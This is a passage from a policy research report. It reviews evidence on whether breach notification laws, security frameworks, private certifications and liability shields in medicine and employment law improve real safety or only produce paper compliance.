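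Another difficulty is that every state had a notification law by 2018, so researchers had to compare late adopters with states that already had one. These comparisons are biased if the effect of a law grows over time, and they make up about 85 percent of the weight in the estimate for lost records. The other 15 percent comes from comparisons with states that had not yet passed a law. In those comparisons, lost records fell by almost 80 percent, but Vaaler and Greenwood give no margin of error for this figure. They repeated the analysis with a newer method designed for this problem and still found no clear drop. A study of liability shields would have more states without a law to use for comparison, because about 40 states have no shield.

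*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu 2024, *MIS Quarterly*) reached the opposite conclusion, that firms had significantly fewer breaches after notification laws took effect. The study also used difference-in-differences and the staggered dates of the state laws, but followed individual firms. The reduction was larger among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data, faced stricter privacy environments, or had more intangible and digital assets. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint IT executives and fix weaknesses in their computer controls, which makes the result more plausible.

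Both studies could be right about the organizations they cover. A state's total includes breaches at many small organizations, which may not have noticed the law or had anyone to act on it. Kim and colleagues measured factors such as executive appointments and control weaknesses, which suggests their sample consists mainly of large public companies. Murciano-Goroff found that large companies responded more. If large companies improved and small ones did not, the change could easily fail to show up in a statewide count.

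Differences in reporting could also explain why the results differ. A notification law brings more breaches to light, which raises a state's recorded total even as better security lowers it. Journalists and investors watch large public companies whether or not a law requires disclosure, so new laws probably reveal fewer hidden breaches at those companies. A firm-level study also avoids some of the confusion about location. Notification laws protect a state's residents wherever the firm is based, but the Clearinghouse database sometimes assigns every lost record to the firm's home state.

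These explanations favor the firm-level result for large companies, but not conclusively. A law that penalizes firms for breaches also gives them a reason to avoid discovering or admitting one, which could explain a fall in known breaches. It would help to know whether breaches that firms cannot hide, such as those where the stolen data appears for sale, fell by as much as the rest.

Evidence on spending fits better with Kim and colleagues. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* (Ashraf and Sunder, 2023) found that firms were more likely to increase security spending after notification laws passed. Ashraf and Sunder argue that the laws reduce risk for shareholders because managers take real steps against attacks.

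### Which parts of a notification law matter

Notification laws differ, and an average across all of them can hide provisions that work. Kesari (2024) compared the provisions using reports of identity theft since 2000. He used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier trend matched its own. For example, if identity theft in Ohio had followed the same path as a mix of Michigan, Missouri and Pennsylvania before its law took effect, a later gap between them would be the estimated effect of the law.

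According to the abstract, which Public Citizen republished, requiring firms to notify a state regulator cut the rate of identity theft reports by about 10 percent. The basic duty to notify customers and a private right to sue each had a small effect. Laws that made firms report even low-risk breaches raised identity theft reports by 4 percent. People who receive many unimportant warnings may start to ignore them, although some of the increase could also come from better-informed victims being more likely to report.

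Earlier research on identity theft had similar results. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found in 2011 that notification laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent, according to Murciano-Goroff. Vaaler and Greenwood also found less identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. Identity theft can fall because customers freeze their credit after being notified of a breach, so none of these results shows that firms became more secure.

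Kesari's result for regulators is still relevant to the state shields, because if firms respond more to a regulator than to the possibility of a suit, a shield from suits may not matter much to them. A legislature might then improve security more with a reporting duty, such as Oklahoma's new requirement to describe safeguards to the attorney general, than with an affirmative defense.

Notification laws are supposed to work partly by making firms fear that customers will leave. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, the home-improvement chain, after its 2014 breach. Thieves had used a vendor's stolen login, as in the Millbrook example, to take 56 million card numbers. The breach affected every store at once, so the researchers compared stores by how close they were to a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, reasoning that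 angry customers could leave more easily if one was nearby. Over 20 weeks, they compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with 114 that did not.

The study found no sign that customers left. Sales at stores near a Lowe's changed by about 0 percent relative to the others, but the margin of error included a fall of about 16 percent. The estimate for the number of visits is more precise. Visits rose by about 1 percent, and a fall of more than 5 percent is unlikely. The figures cover only debit-card purchases through one bank, so a customer who switched to cash would look like one who had left. If anything, the study therefore exaggerates how many left.

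One hardware chain cannot represent all firms, and people may care more about a breach at a bank or a clinic. But if customers rarely punish firms for breaches, notification laws must rely more on fear of lawsuits, which Hydari and colleagues list as the other way these laws might improve security. A liability shield weakens that fear, so in a state with both laws, it could undo part of whatever the notification law achieves, unless the practices the shield rewards make up for the loss.

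### Does following a security framework prevent breaches?

Comparing firms that follow a framework with firms that don't can mislead, because the two groups differ in many other ways. In Murciano-Goroff's hacking model, companies with busy websites had about 21 times the odds of a publicized hack compared with companies with quiet ones, a far larger difference than the one linked to older software. If framework users are even slightly more likely to have busy websites, a comparison that ignores website traffic would make the framework look harmful.

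Miller and Tucker's hospital study is an example of this. Before they controlled for hospital characteristics, encryption was associated with a 1.2 percentage point higher chance of a publicized data loss. Controlling for size, finances and patients cut that to 0.6 points, and adding the hospital's other computer systems cut it to 0.4. Differences between the hospitals that used encryption and those that didn't therefore accounted for two-thirds of the apparent harm. There is no way to know how much of the rest would disappear with better information.

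The bias can also make a framework look better than it is. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations for five basic controls, including firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use which accounts. In publicity for the scheme, the government says that organizations with these controls make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. The controls may not have caused all of that difference, because organizations that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with.

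Suppose 2 percent of careful firms and 10 percent of careless ones make a claim each year, and the certificate itself does nothing. If 80 percent of certified firms are careful, compared with 10 percent of the rest, then 3.6 percent of certified firms will make a claim and 9.2 percent of the others. Certified firms would be 61 percent less likely to make a claim even though the certificate prevented none. With these invented rates, selection alone could produce a gap of at most 80 percent, so a gap of 92 percent would suggest either a real benefit or a wider difference between careful and careless firms.

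Comparing the British scheme's two levels could help. The basic level relies on a self-completed questionnaire, while the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a hands-on technical test of the same controls. If claims were much lower at the higher level among firms of similar size and industry, that would suggest that having the controls matters more than having a certificate. It would not be proof, because the most careful firms may choose the harder test.

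After a merchant loses card data, investigators examine its systems closely and may well find that it was violating the payment-card industry's security standard. This doesn't show that compliance would have prevented the theft, because an equally thorough investigation might find violations just as often at merchants that had no breach. A useful study would have the same investigators inspect both kinds of merchant without knowing which had been breached.

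An ISO 27001 certificate may cover only part of a company, such as one data center. In a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies, a breach elsewhere in the company would count against the standard, even though the standard wasn't applied there. Researchers would need to know the scope of each certificate and where each breach began, but public breach reports often leave that out.

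Even spending on security does not always go with fewer breaches. A review by Hydari and colleagues describes a study that linked security investment to fewer breaches at organizations that relied little on digital technology, but to more breaches at highly digital ones. The proposed explanation is that skilled hackers take heavy security spending as a sign that a firm has something worth stealing. Another study in the review found that firms improved their security after being told about their own vulnerabilities. Notifying firms in this way is cheaper than a liability shield and preserves their legal reasons to be careful.

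Researchers could get a more reliable answer by finding firms that adopted a framework for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. The British government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts since 2014, so researchers could compare suppliers that had to get certified with similar suppliers whose contracts did not require it. Miller and Tucker took this approach with the encryption exemption. It measures the effect on firms that comply because of an outside incentive, which are the firms a shield is meant to attract.

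An insurer could go further and run an experiment, offering free help with certification to a randomly chosen half of its customers. It would then compare claims in the two halves, counting every customer whether or not it accepted the offer. Suppose 5 percent of customers without the offer make a claim each year, the offer raises the share with a certificate from 10 to 40 percent, and a certificate cuts a customer's risk of a claim by 40 percent. About 4.4 percent of customers with the offer would then make a claim each year. The insurer would need about 18,000 customers in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in one year.

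## Audits and studies of paper compliance

A court applying a liability shield could mistake a written security program for good security, much as Miller and Tucker's data could not distinguish partial from full encryption. The risk is greatest if the framework is so flexible that no firm can fail it.

### Can a firm fail a NIST framework?

In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi (2025) argues that NIST's frameworks cannot serve as a test of reasonable care because they do not prescribe any particular conduct. A firm using the Cybersecurity Framework describes the protections it has in a "Current Profile" and the ones it wants in a "Target Profile". It chooses which of the framework's items to include in the target, and none is compulsory. The framework also describes four tiers of readiness, but a firm can stay in the lowest tier if moving up would cost too much. According to Choi, a firm's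 tier does not indicate how likely it is to suffer a breach.

Under one item in the 2018 version, firms should fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The item refers to controls in SP 800-53 for details, but these let each firm decide how often to look for weaknesses and how quickly to fix them. Millbrook could satisfy the item by recording its exempted server as an accepted risk, which would not stop the thief from logging in.

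Choi thinks NIST writes flexible frameworks because its earlier attempt at uniform standards failed. In the two decades after 1965, the agency issued more than 120 federal computing standards, on subjects from magnetic tape to programming languages. It later withdrew nearly all of them, except in cryptography. He concludes that no agency can write down the one right way to develop software, because developers have never agreed on one.

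Choi cites several more hopeful scholars. William McGeveran, for example, sees a "broad consensus" among security experts about the core of a firm's duty, because NIST's framework does not conflict with private standards. The Biden administration's plan for a software liability shield, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers* (2023), called for an "adaptable" framework that would draw on NIST's guidance and change as new tools appeared. This approach makes sense because a rigid list would soon require obsolete practices. Rules based on measurable results also have problems, because firms can game the measure, as Cary Coglianese has warned.

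Still, experts who agree on what a security program should cover may disagree on how fast a firm should fix a flaw, and the outcome of a lawsuit is likely to depend on how fast the firm fixed it. Choi also quotes Charlotte Tschider, who thinks flexible standards make it very hard for courts to decide whether a firm's practices were reasonable.

Choi's argument is strongest where a law rewards firms only for using the Cybersecurity Framework. Ohio's law also requires a firm to follow its own security program, so if the firm promised to fix serious flaws within 30 days, a court could check whether it did. But this gives the firm a reason to promise less. A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the deadlines itself, or by accepting only more specific standards, such as the payment card industry's.

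NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has the same weakness. Developers choose their own measurements and decide what level of risk is acceptable, and NIST describes it as voluntary and not a checklist. Choi thinks NIST's planned benchmarks and testing methods could make the framework a more meaningful standard. Without them, it would be hard to show that a developer had failed to follow it.

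### Certificates that careless firms could also get

A certificate seems to solve this problem, because an outsider decides whether the firm qualifies. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) uses certificates this way. It restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13 and usually requires a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, approves private organizations to certify apps and websites. Certified companies face more lenient enforcement in return for following rules that are supposed to protect children at least as well as the law does.

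Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children, including 237 that they could link to one of the seven approved certifiers. They ran each app for ten minutes while a program tapped the screen at random and the phone recorded what data the app read and where it sent them. No parent had given consent, so an app that sent out the phone's location might have broken the law.

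About 57 percent of all the apps were potentially in violation. Certified apps did somewhat better on encryption, but worse on two other measures.

| What the app did | All apps | Certified apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact details without consent | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Sent data to services that ban their use in children's apps | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| Sent personal data without adequate encryption | 40.0% | 32.5% |

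Results differed widely between certifiers. TRUSTe had certified 24 of the 237 apps, and 10 of those sent out location or contact details. Among the other certified apps, 14 of 213 did so, or 6.6 percent, and the gap between that and the 4.8 percent average could easily be chance. Two certifiers, the Children's Advertising Review Unit and the Entertainment Software Rating Board, had 2 such apps out of 109. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since a group of 109 apps with the average rate would do as well about one time in ten. TRUSTe's 24 apps also came from just seven companies, so one company's habits could account for several of the failures.

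The study cannot show whether certification improved any app. Companies that collect a lot of data may be the most likely to seek certification, so certified apps could look bad even if certification had improved each one. Some of the data collection may also have been legal under COPPA exemptions that an automated test cannot assess.

AppCensus' *Our children's apps aren't directed at children* reports that many companies named in the study replied that COPPA did not cover their apps. This is hard to accept, because every app in the study was in a Google program for family apps whose developers had agreed to comply with COPPA. The Bloomberg Law commentary *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection* accused Serge Egelman, one of the researchers, of a conflict of interest because he had founded AppCensus, a company that scans apps. That is a good reason to want an independent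 test, but certifiers also have a financial interest, because they charge the companies they certify.

Few companies had obtained a certificate. TRUSTe's chief executive said in 2017 that it had certified only 20 companies under COPPA. One likely reason is that companies without a certificate faced little risk of enforcement. In comments to the FTC, the Center for Digital Democracy counted only 31 enforcement actions in the law's first 20 years.

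In August 2021, Aristotle International became the first certifier the FTC removed from its approved list. FTC staff had questioned whether it was monitoring its members closely enough. Reyes and colleagues had found only one app certified by Aristotle, and it showed none of the problems they counted for each certifier. Testing a few certified products therefore can't replace examining how the certifier works.

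TRUSTe also sold a general privacy seal to websites. The seal offered no legal protection, but sites hoped it would attract customers. Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites, about half a million in all. He used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. It entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail arrived, and it installed the programs each site offered and checked them for spyware.

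Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without the seal. The gap remained after Edelman accounted for a site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

Edelman's analysis starts from a simple condition. Seeing a seal should make a customer more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

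The seal is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In his data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones, so a customer who knew this would have trusted a site less on seeing it.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, saying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because if mostly bad sites applied, the certified sites could all have improved and still been worse than average as a group.

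TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also checked different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for TRUSTe's seal. Edelman, who served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, acknowledged this but argued that customers saw the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. A judge or juror could similarly mistake a security certificate that covers only part of a company for evidence about the whole company.

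The seal also seems to have attracted less trustworthy sites over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006 were. Edelman applied recent ratings to the earlier members, so he could not tell whether a site had changed. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which worse sites then exploited. Legal protection could aggravate this, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits is worth most to firms that expect to be sued.

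### When judges credit a policy

Employment law has a closer parallel to Ohio's affirmative defense. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer can defeat some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it proves that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. The defense is not available if the supervisor's harassment led to a firing or demotion.

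Most employers had these programs before the Court decided to give credit for them. Kalev (2020) reports that by 1997, 95 percent of American companies had a grievance procedure for harassment and 75 percent had mandatory training. The rulings could not have caused this, although some companies probably adopted the programs hoping that courts would give them credit.

*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) uses a survey that asked 805 employers when they had adopted each program between 1971 and 2002. Because surveys of harassment are unreliable, partly because training makes people more likely to recognize and report it, Dobbin and Kalev used federal records of how many managers were women, reasoning that harassment drives women out of their jobs. They estimated how each employer's numbers changed after it adopted a program, accounting for its other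 policies and for trends in its state and industry.

Grievance procedures did not help overall. In workplaces where women held fewer than 6.7 percent of management jobs, the share of Black, Hispanic and Asian American women in management fell after employers introduced these procedures. This fits with surveys in which women who complained often faced retaliation, as did 66 percent in one survey of federal workers. After employers introduced training for all employees, which usually lists forbidden behavior, the share of white women in management fell.

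Training for managers had better results. It taught them to recognize harassment and step in, and treated them as potential allies of victims rather than as suspects. In workplaces with the fewest women managers, the share of white women in management rose by about 16 percent, so a share of 5.0 percent would become 5.8 percent. In workplaces where women held more than 37.5 percent of management jobs, the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian American women in management rose by 14 to 16 percent.

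The measure is indirect, and employers did not adopt programs at random. A company might have introduced a grievance procedure because women were already leaving. But that would not easily explain why training managers and training employees had opposite results. The researchers also made 48 estimates, covering three programs, four groups of women and four levels of women in management. A few would probably look significant by chance, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single estimate.

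Judges have often credited compliance programs without asking whether they worked. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded how judges treated 45 kinds of policies and procedures. Over time, judges became more likely to treat the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated.

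*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), a later analysis of the same opinions, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges accepted their policies without examining them. Judges did so for about half of the policies they considered, and found about a quarter inadequate. The link with employer victories was stronger for liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees.

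In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still counted the policy in the employer's favor, writing that "any reasonable policy will do." In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), by contrast, the court looked at how the employer had applied its rule against hiring relatives. The company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and the woman it had refused to promote won her case.

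It is hard to know how much the policies affected the results. A judge who already thinks an employee's case is weak may cite the employer's policy as one more reason to reject it, even though the employer would have won without the policy.

Judges may also be more skeptical in data breach cases. Edelman and colleagues found that judges relied on policies most when they had to decide something unobservable, such as an employer's motive. In Okafor's suit, both sides can see which server the thief used, and Millbrook has to prove that it conformed to the framework. But many judges know less about computer security than about workplaces, which could make a certificate more persuasive.

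### Buying security and using it

Hospitals offer more direct evidence about computer security. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguished "substantive" adopters, which built security into their daily work, from "symbolic" adopters, which had the tools mainly for show. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller and older and to belong to smaller hospital systems.

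Using more security tools did not by itself reduce breaches at hospitals. Lead author Corey Angst said in Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* that symbolic adopters could not use the tools effectively to prevent breaches. Substantive adopters benefited, but only after some time. Iowa's spending test would treat the two groups alike if they spent the same amount.

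A seemingly contrary result appears in the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018), in which coauthor Emily Block said that symbolic adopters had fewer breaches than serious ones. She compared the symbolic adopters to people who put an alarm company's sign on the lawn but never turn on the alarm. The two results are compatible because one concerns how many breaches a hospital has and the other concerns how much its security tools help. Large hospitals hold more records and get more attention, so they could have more known breaches even with better security. Counting breaches alone could therefore make symbolic adoption look more effective than serious adoption.

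The researchers used a statistical model to infer which hospitals were symbolic adopters, and did not visit hospitals to see whether staff used the tools. Some small, old hospitals with excellent security may therefore be in the wrong group. The study's evidence that the value of security tools varies between hospitals is stronger than its evidence that insincere adoption is the reason.

### Who pays the checker

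Certifiers and courts had different reasons to miss paper compliance.

| Program | Who chooses and pays the checker | What the checker examines | What happens to failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA certificate | The company, from a list the FTC approves | The company's data practices | The company can lose its certificate, and the FTC can still act |
| TRUSTe privacy seal | The website, for up to $7,999 a year | Mainly the site's own account of its practices | Two lost their seals in ten years |
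| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The website, for up to $7,000 a year | The site's practices and its record of complaints | Sites with a poor complaint record do not qualify |
| Harassment program | Nobody, until an employee sues and a court assigns a judge | Often only whether the policy exists | The employer loses the defense |
| Hospital security tools | Usually nobody outside the hospital | Nothing, unless a regulator investigates | Usually nothing before a breach |

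A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it certifies loses money when it is strict. If TRUSTe had withdrawn its seal from the 50 untrustworthy sites in Edelman's comparison, it could have lost up to $400,000 a year. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints about its members from January 2003 onward and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2014, it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

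Fees cannot be the whole explanation, because BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, also charged the sites it certified, yet only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's data (about 1 percent) were untrustworthy. With so few failures, the low rate could be due to chance, but BBBOnLine also evaluated applicants in more detail. It required them to belong to a local bureau, which had its own rules and could investigate a nearby business more easily.

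Some other programs have worked because someone could check the results and failure had consequences. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that the number of women and minority managers rose when employers agreed with the government on hiring or promotion goals and deadlines. NIST's encryption standards have lasted partly because the federal government requires them in equipment it buys. They are also easier to test than a security program, because a tester can check whether encryption software produces the specified output. Manager training, however, seems to have worked without an outside check. Unlike a policy in a handbook, it gave people with authority something specific to do.

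Edelman proposed making certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care, and publishing the complaints they receive about their members. Either change would discourage certifiers from approving bad companies, and both could apply to private bodies that verify AI developers' practices. But certifiers would probably respond to liability by charging more or turning away risky applicants, including some that need help.

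Careful checking is also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 privacy seals when it closed the program to new applicants. Such delays would be a serious problem for a shield open to every business in Ohio, but less serious for one limited to the few companies that develop frontier AI.

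## Natural experiments in medicine, aviation and environmental law

Studies of certificates and policies show how a firm can satisfy a checker without becoming safer. To learn whether liability itself affects safety, researchers have studied fields where a law or court decision abruptly changed liability. Some of these changes offered protection in return for specified conduct, as Ohio's law does, so they can show whether the offer changes behavior. Others removed liability and required little or nothing in return, as Tennessee's bar on class actions does. These can show how much care the threat of a lawsuit was producing, and therefore what a legislature gives up when it grants a shield.

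### Maine's guideline defense

In 1990, Maine offered doctors much the same bargain that Ohio later offered businesses. Doctors in four specialties could join a state project and, if a patient later sued, argue as an affirmative defense that they had followed one of the project's clinical guidelines. The Maine Legislature's *House Amendment to S.P. 782, L.D. 2023* extended the defense to the doctor's employer.

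Maine mainly wanted to reduce "defensive medicine", the tests and treatments that doctors order mostly to protect themselves from lawsuits. One guideline, for example, told emergency doctors when they could safely skip neck X-rays after a car crash. Maine's offer should have been easier to accept than Ohio's, because doctors save time by doing less, whereas Ohio wants firms to build security programs, which they have to pay for.

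Most doctors did accept it. *Medical Malpractice* (Mello and Kachalia, 2016), a review for the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, reports that participation ranged from 58 percent in anesthesiology to 90 percent in obstetrics and gynecology. Yet five years into the project, a participating doctor had relied on a guideline in only one reported claim. The project lapsed around 2000, before any court had tested the defense.

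Maine's defense lawyers had doubted from the start that anyone could write a guideline general enough for the profession to accept and specific enough to settle a particular lawsuit. They also worried that jurors would think less of a doctor who seemed to work from a checklist. The lawyer and the insurer usually choose the defense, so a doctor who joined the project for protection could not count on them to use it. A firm like Millbrook could have the same problem with its insurer's lawyers.

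Federal evaluators tested whether the project had changed obstetric care by comparing Maine in the four years after the guidelines took effect with Maine in the five years before, and with Vermont and New Hampshire. Cesarean rates fell among participating doctors, but they fell by as much or more in the comparison groups. Participants improved more than other doctors at following the guideline on fetal distress. They were also more likely to document that they had followed the guidelines, which could reflect better care or only better record-keeping.

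The result for fetal distress could be due to chance. A grant summary on Grantome lists five obstetric guidelines for evaluation. If the project had no effect and each guideline got one independent test at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 23 percent. Vermont was also an imperfect comparison, because in 1992 it passed its own law allowing a guideline defense. The evaluators did not examine whether mothers and babies were healthier as a result of the project.

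Only one in five doctors reported changing anything because of the project, and many believed they already followed the guidelines. This matches the outcome in the economic model in which a firm gains protection without changing its behavior. Even so, 38 percent of the doctors thought the project had reduced their malpractice risk.

GAO's *Maine Practice Guidelines* (1995), a report by Congress's audit agency, found too little data to judge the effect on defensive medicine as a whole. The state's main insurer would have had to combine records from six incompatible systems, and doctors had recorded diagnoses and procedures inconsistently. Ohio could have avoided the same difficulty by deciding what data to collect before its shield took effect.

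Florida tried a narrower version for cesarean sections from 1994 to 1998. Only 20 percent of obstetricians joined, and Mello and Kachalia found no known case of a participant using the defense by January 1998. They considered the state experiments too limited to provide evidence for or against guideline shields.

### What a shield would have changed in Oregon

Oregon never adopted a guideline shield, but researchers used its old malpractice claims to estimate what one would have done. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Kachalia et al., 2014) reviewed claims from 2002 to 2009 to determine whether a guideline had applied to the patient's care, whether a shield would have changed who won, and whether following the guideline could have prevented the injury. It assumed the shield would cover every guideline in a large national database, far more than Maine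 covered.

The counts below come from three accounts of the study: Mello and Kachalia's review, a column on the medical site KevinMD (2014), and *Carilion Medical Center*, a set of project summaries from AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the research.

| Finding | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 907 |
| A guideline applied | 133 |
| A guideline applied and the doctor followed it | About half of the 133 |
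| A shield would have changed the result in the doctor's favor | 3 |
| The result would have changed in the patient's favor if patients could also use the guideline | 14 |
| Following the guideline might have prevented the injury | 41 |

According to the study's abstract, 1 percent of 266 claims would have changed in the doctor's favor, while Mello and Kachalia put the share at less than 1 percent of a sample of over 900. Both figures are consistent with three claims changing. So few would have changed because most claims involved care that no guideline covered, and because doctors who had followed a guideline usually won anyway. Courts in every state already let expert witnesses discuss guidelines, so a formal shield would mainly have given the guidelines more weight and let doctors raise them earlier.

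Data breach suits may differ on the first point, because a framework like NIST's covers a firm's whole security program and would be relevant to most breaches. The second point probably applies to them too, since a firm that can prove it conformed to a respected framework already has good evidence that it took reasonable care.

The Oregon figures also help explain why Maine's defense went unused. Mello and Kachalia estimate that Maine's guidelines covered 3 to 4 percent of medical practice in the state. If Maine had 100 malpractice claims a year (an invented figure), three or four would have involved a guideline. If doctors had followed the guideline in half of those, the defense would have been available about nine times in five years, mostly to doctors who would probably have won without it.

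The findings on preventable injuries are more hopeful. Doctors had failed to follow a guideline in roughly 67 claims, and following it might have prevented the injury in 41 of them, or about 60 percent. In one case, a patient at high risk of blood clots did not get preventive medication. But the study could not measure how many more doctors would follow guidelines in return for legal protection. If that protection raised adherence from 50 to 60 percent, it would prevent about a fifth of the 41 injuries, or eight in a sample of 907 claims. The reviewers also knew how each case had turned out, which can make an injury look easier to prevent than it was.

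In a survey of more than 2,000 Oregon health care providers, 82 percent agreed that a liability shield would make them follow guidelines more closely. In Maine, where doctors had a real shield, only 20 percent reported changing their practice. The questions and the doctors differed, but the gap is a good reason to distrust predictions by firms or lobbyists about how firms would respond to an offer of protection.

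AHRQ also reports that a shield would have resolved 9.5 percent of the claims faster. It estimates savings of $4 million for 2008, before the cost of running the program, which would include choosing guidelines and keeping them up to date. Mello and Kachalia warn that medical societies might weaken their guidelines if they knew courts would use them to protect doctors. Maine ran that risk because the people who chose its guidelines were mostly doctors.

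### Doctors respond when the legal standard changes

Malpractice law gives better evidence on a different question, which is whether professionals change their practice when courts change what counts as reasonable care. American courts once judged a doctor's care against that of other doctors in the same area. Over several decades, states switched at different times to a national standard. The switch gave doctors a legal reason to operate more in areas with unusually few surgeries and less in areas with unusually many.

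Frakes and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* using yearly surgery rates for each county. After a state adopted the national standard, local surgery rates moved toward the national rate, especially in rural counties. In an earlier paper (2013), Michael Frakes estimated that the switch closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between state and national rates for various treatments and tests. For example, if a state performed cesareans in 16 percent of births and the national rate was 20 percent, its rate would rise to between 17.2 and 18 percent. He found no accompanying change in patients' health.

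Both studies compare states that switched with states that had not yet switched. Their results could be misleading if the states that switched were already becoming more like the rest of the country, perhaps because a growing share of their doctors had trained elsewhere. Still, other influences could produce the whole pattern only if they coincided with the legal change in many states.

Frakes and Jena looked at the quality of care rather than the amount. They found that caps on damages, which reduce what a negligent doctor's insurer pays, had little effect on quality. Doctors may respond more to a change in the legal standard of care. Their explanation is that malpractice law mostly holds doctors to what other doctors already do, so changing the pressure to meet that standard won't improve care much if nearly everyone meets it.

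The Frakes studies are some of the best evidence for a conditional shield. They suggest that a law specifying good practices might change behavior more than the size of the damages would predict. But the standard they examined applied to every doctor in a state, whereas a voluntary shield would reach only the firms that seek it. Practice also moved toward the average from both above and below, so a shield could still discourage firms from exceeding its requirements.

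The standard of care may change again. The American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges, recently adopted a section on medical guidelines. Under the text quoted in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, proof that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline may be enough to show that the doctor met an acceptable standard of care. Two of the institute's members, Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, object that past cases do not support the rule and that it does not treat patients' use of guidelines equally. Courts are free to reject the rule. If only some states adopt it, researchers will have another chance to measure the effects of protecting doctors who follow guidelines.

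### Patients who could not sue

Military hospitals let researchers study what happens without malpractice suits. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) covers a period when active-duty patients could not sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their family members treated at the same hospital could. Everyone in the military health system, including active-duty patients, could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

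The researchers used a version of difference-in-differences, with patients who could always sue as a comparison group to account for other differences between the two kinds of hospital. Suppose care for active-duty patients costs $10,000 at civilian hospitals and $9,000 at military ones, while care for other patients costs $10,000 and $9,500. Military hospitals are $500 cheaper even for patients who can sue, so only the other $500 of the $1,000 gap for active-duty patients reflects immunity. (These figures are invented to match the size of the result.) The researchers also studied closures of military hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients into civilian hospitals where they could sue.

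The records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Both methods found that hospital care fell by about 5 percent when patients could not sue. Diagnostic testing fell by 22 percent, according to *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by NBER, the research organization that first released the paper. The study found no measurable harm to patients in outcomes such as deaths and readmissions.

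The finding on patients' health is less certain than the one on spending. Active-duty patients are young and fit, so few die in hospital and a modest increase in deaths would be hard to detect. The same doctors also treated family members who could sue, so they may have kept the same cautious habits with everyone. Doctors in civilian practice might respond differently, because more of them earn money from each test they order.

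This study is weaker evidence for shielding firms that hold customer data than for shielding doctors. Doctors can order extra tests at an insurer's expense, which encourages too much caution, while many of these firms probably spend too little on security already. Removing liability may still cut waste without hurting anyone when firms buy security products mainly to have something to show a jury.

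### Approval before sale: medical devices

Most of the medical shields depended on someone judging a doctor's conduct after an injury. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court gave medical device makers protection that depends instead on approval before sale. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding review. The Court held that, because of this approval, federal law barred state claims that would require the device to be safer than the FDA required.

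This protection is closer to full immunity than Ohio's defense. A judge can often dismiss a case early, because nobody disputes whether the FDA approved the device. Patients can still sue if a company broke a state rule that matches a federal one, for example by making a device that differed from the approved design. The maker therefore has to keep to the approved design but has less legal reason to improve on it.

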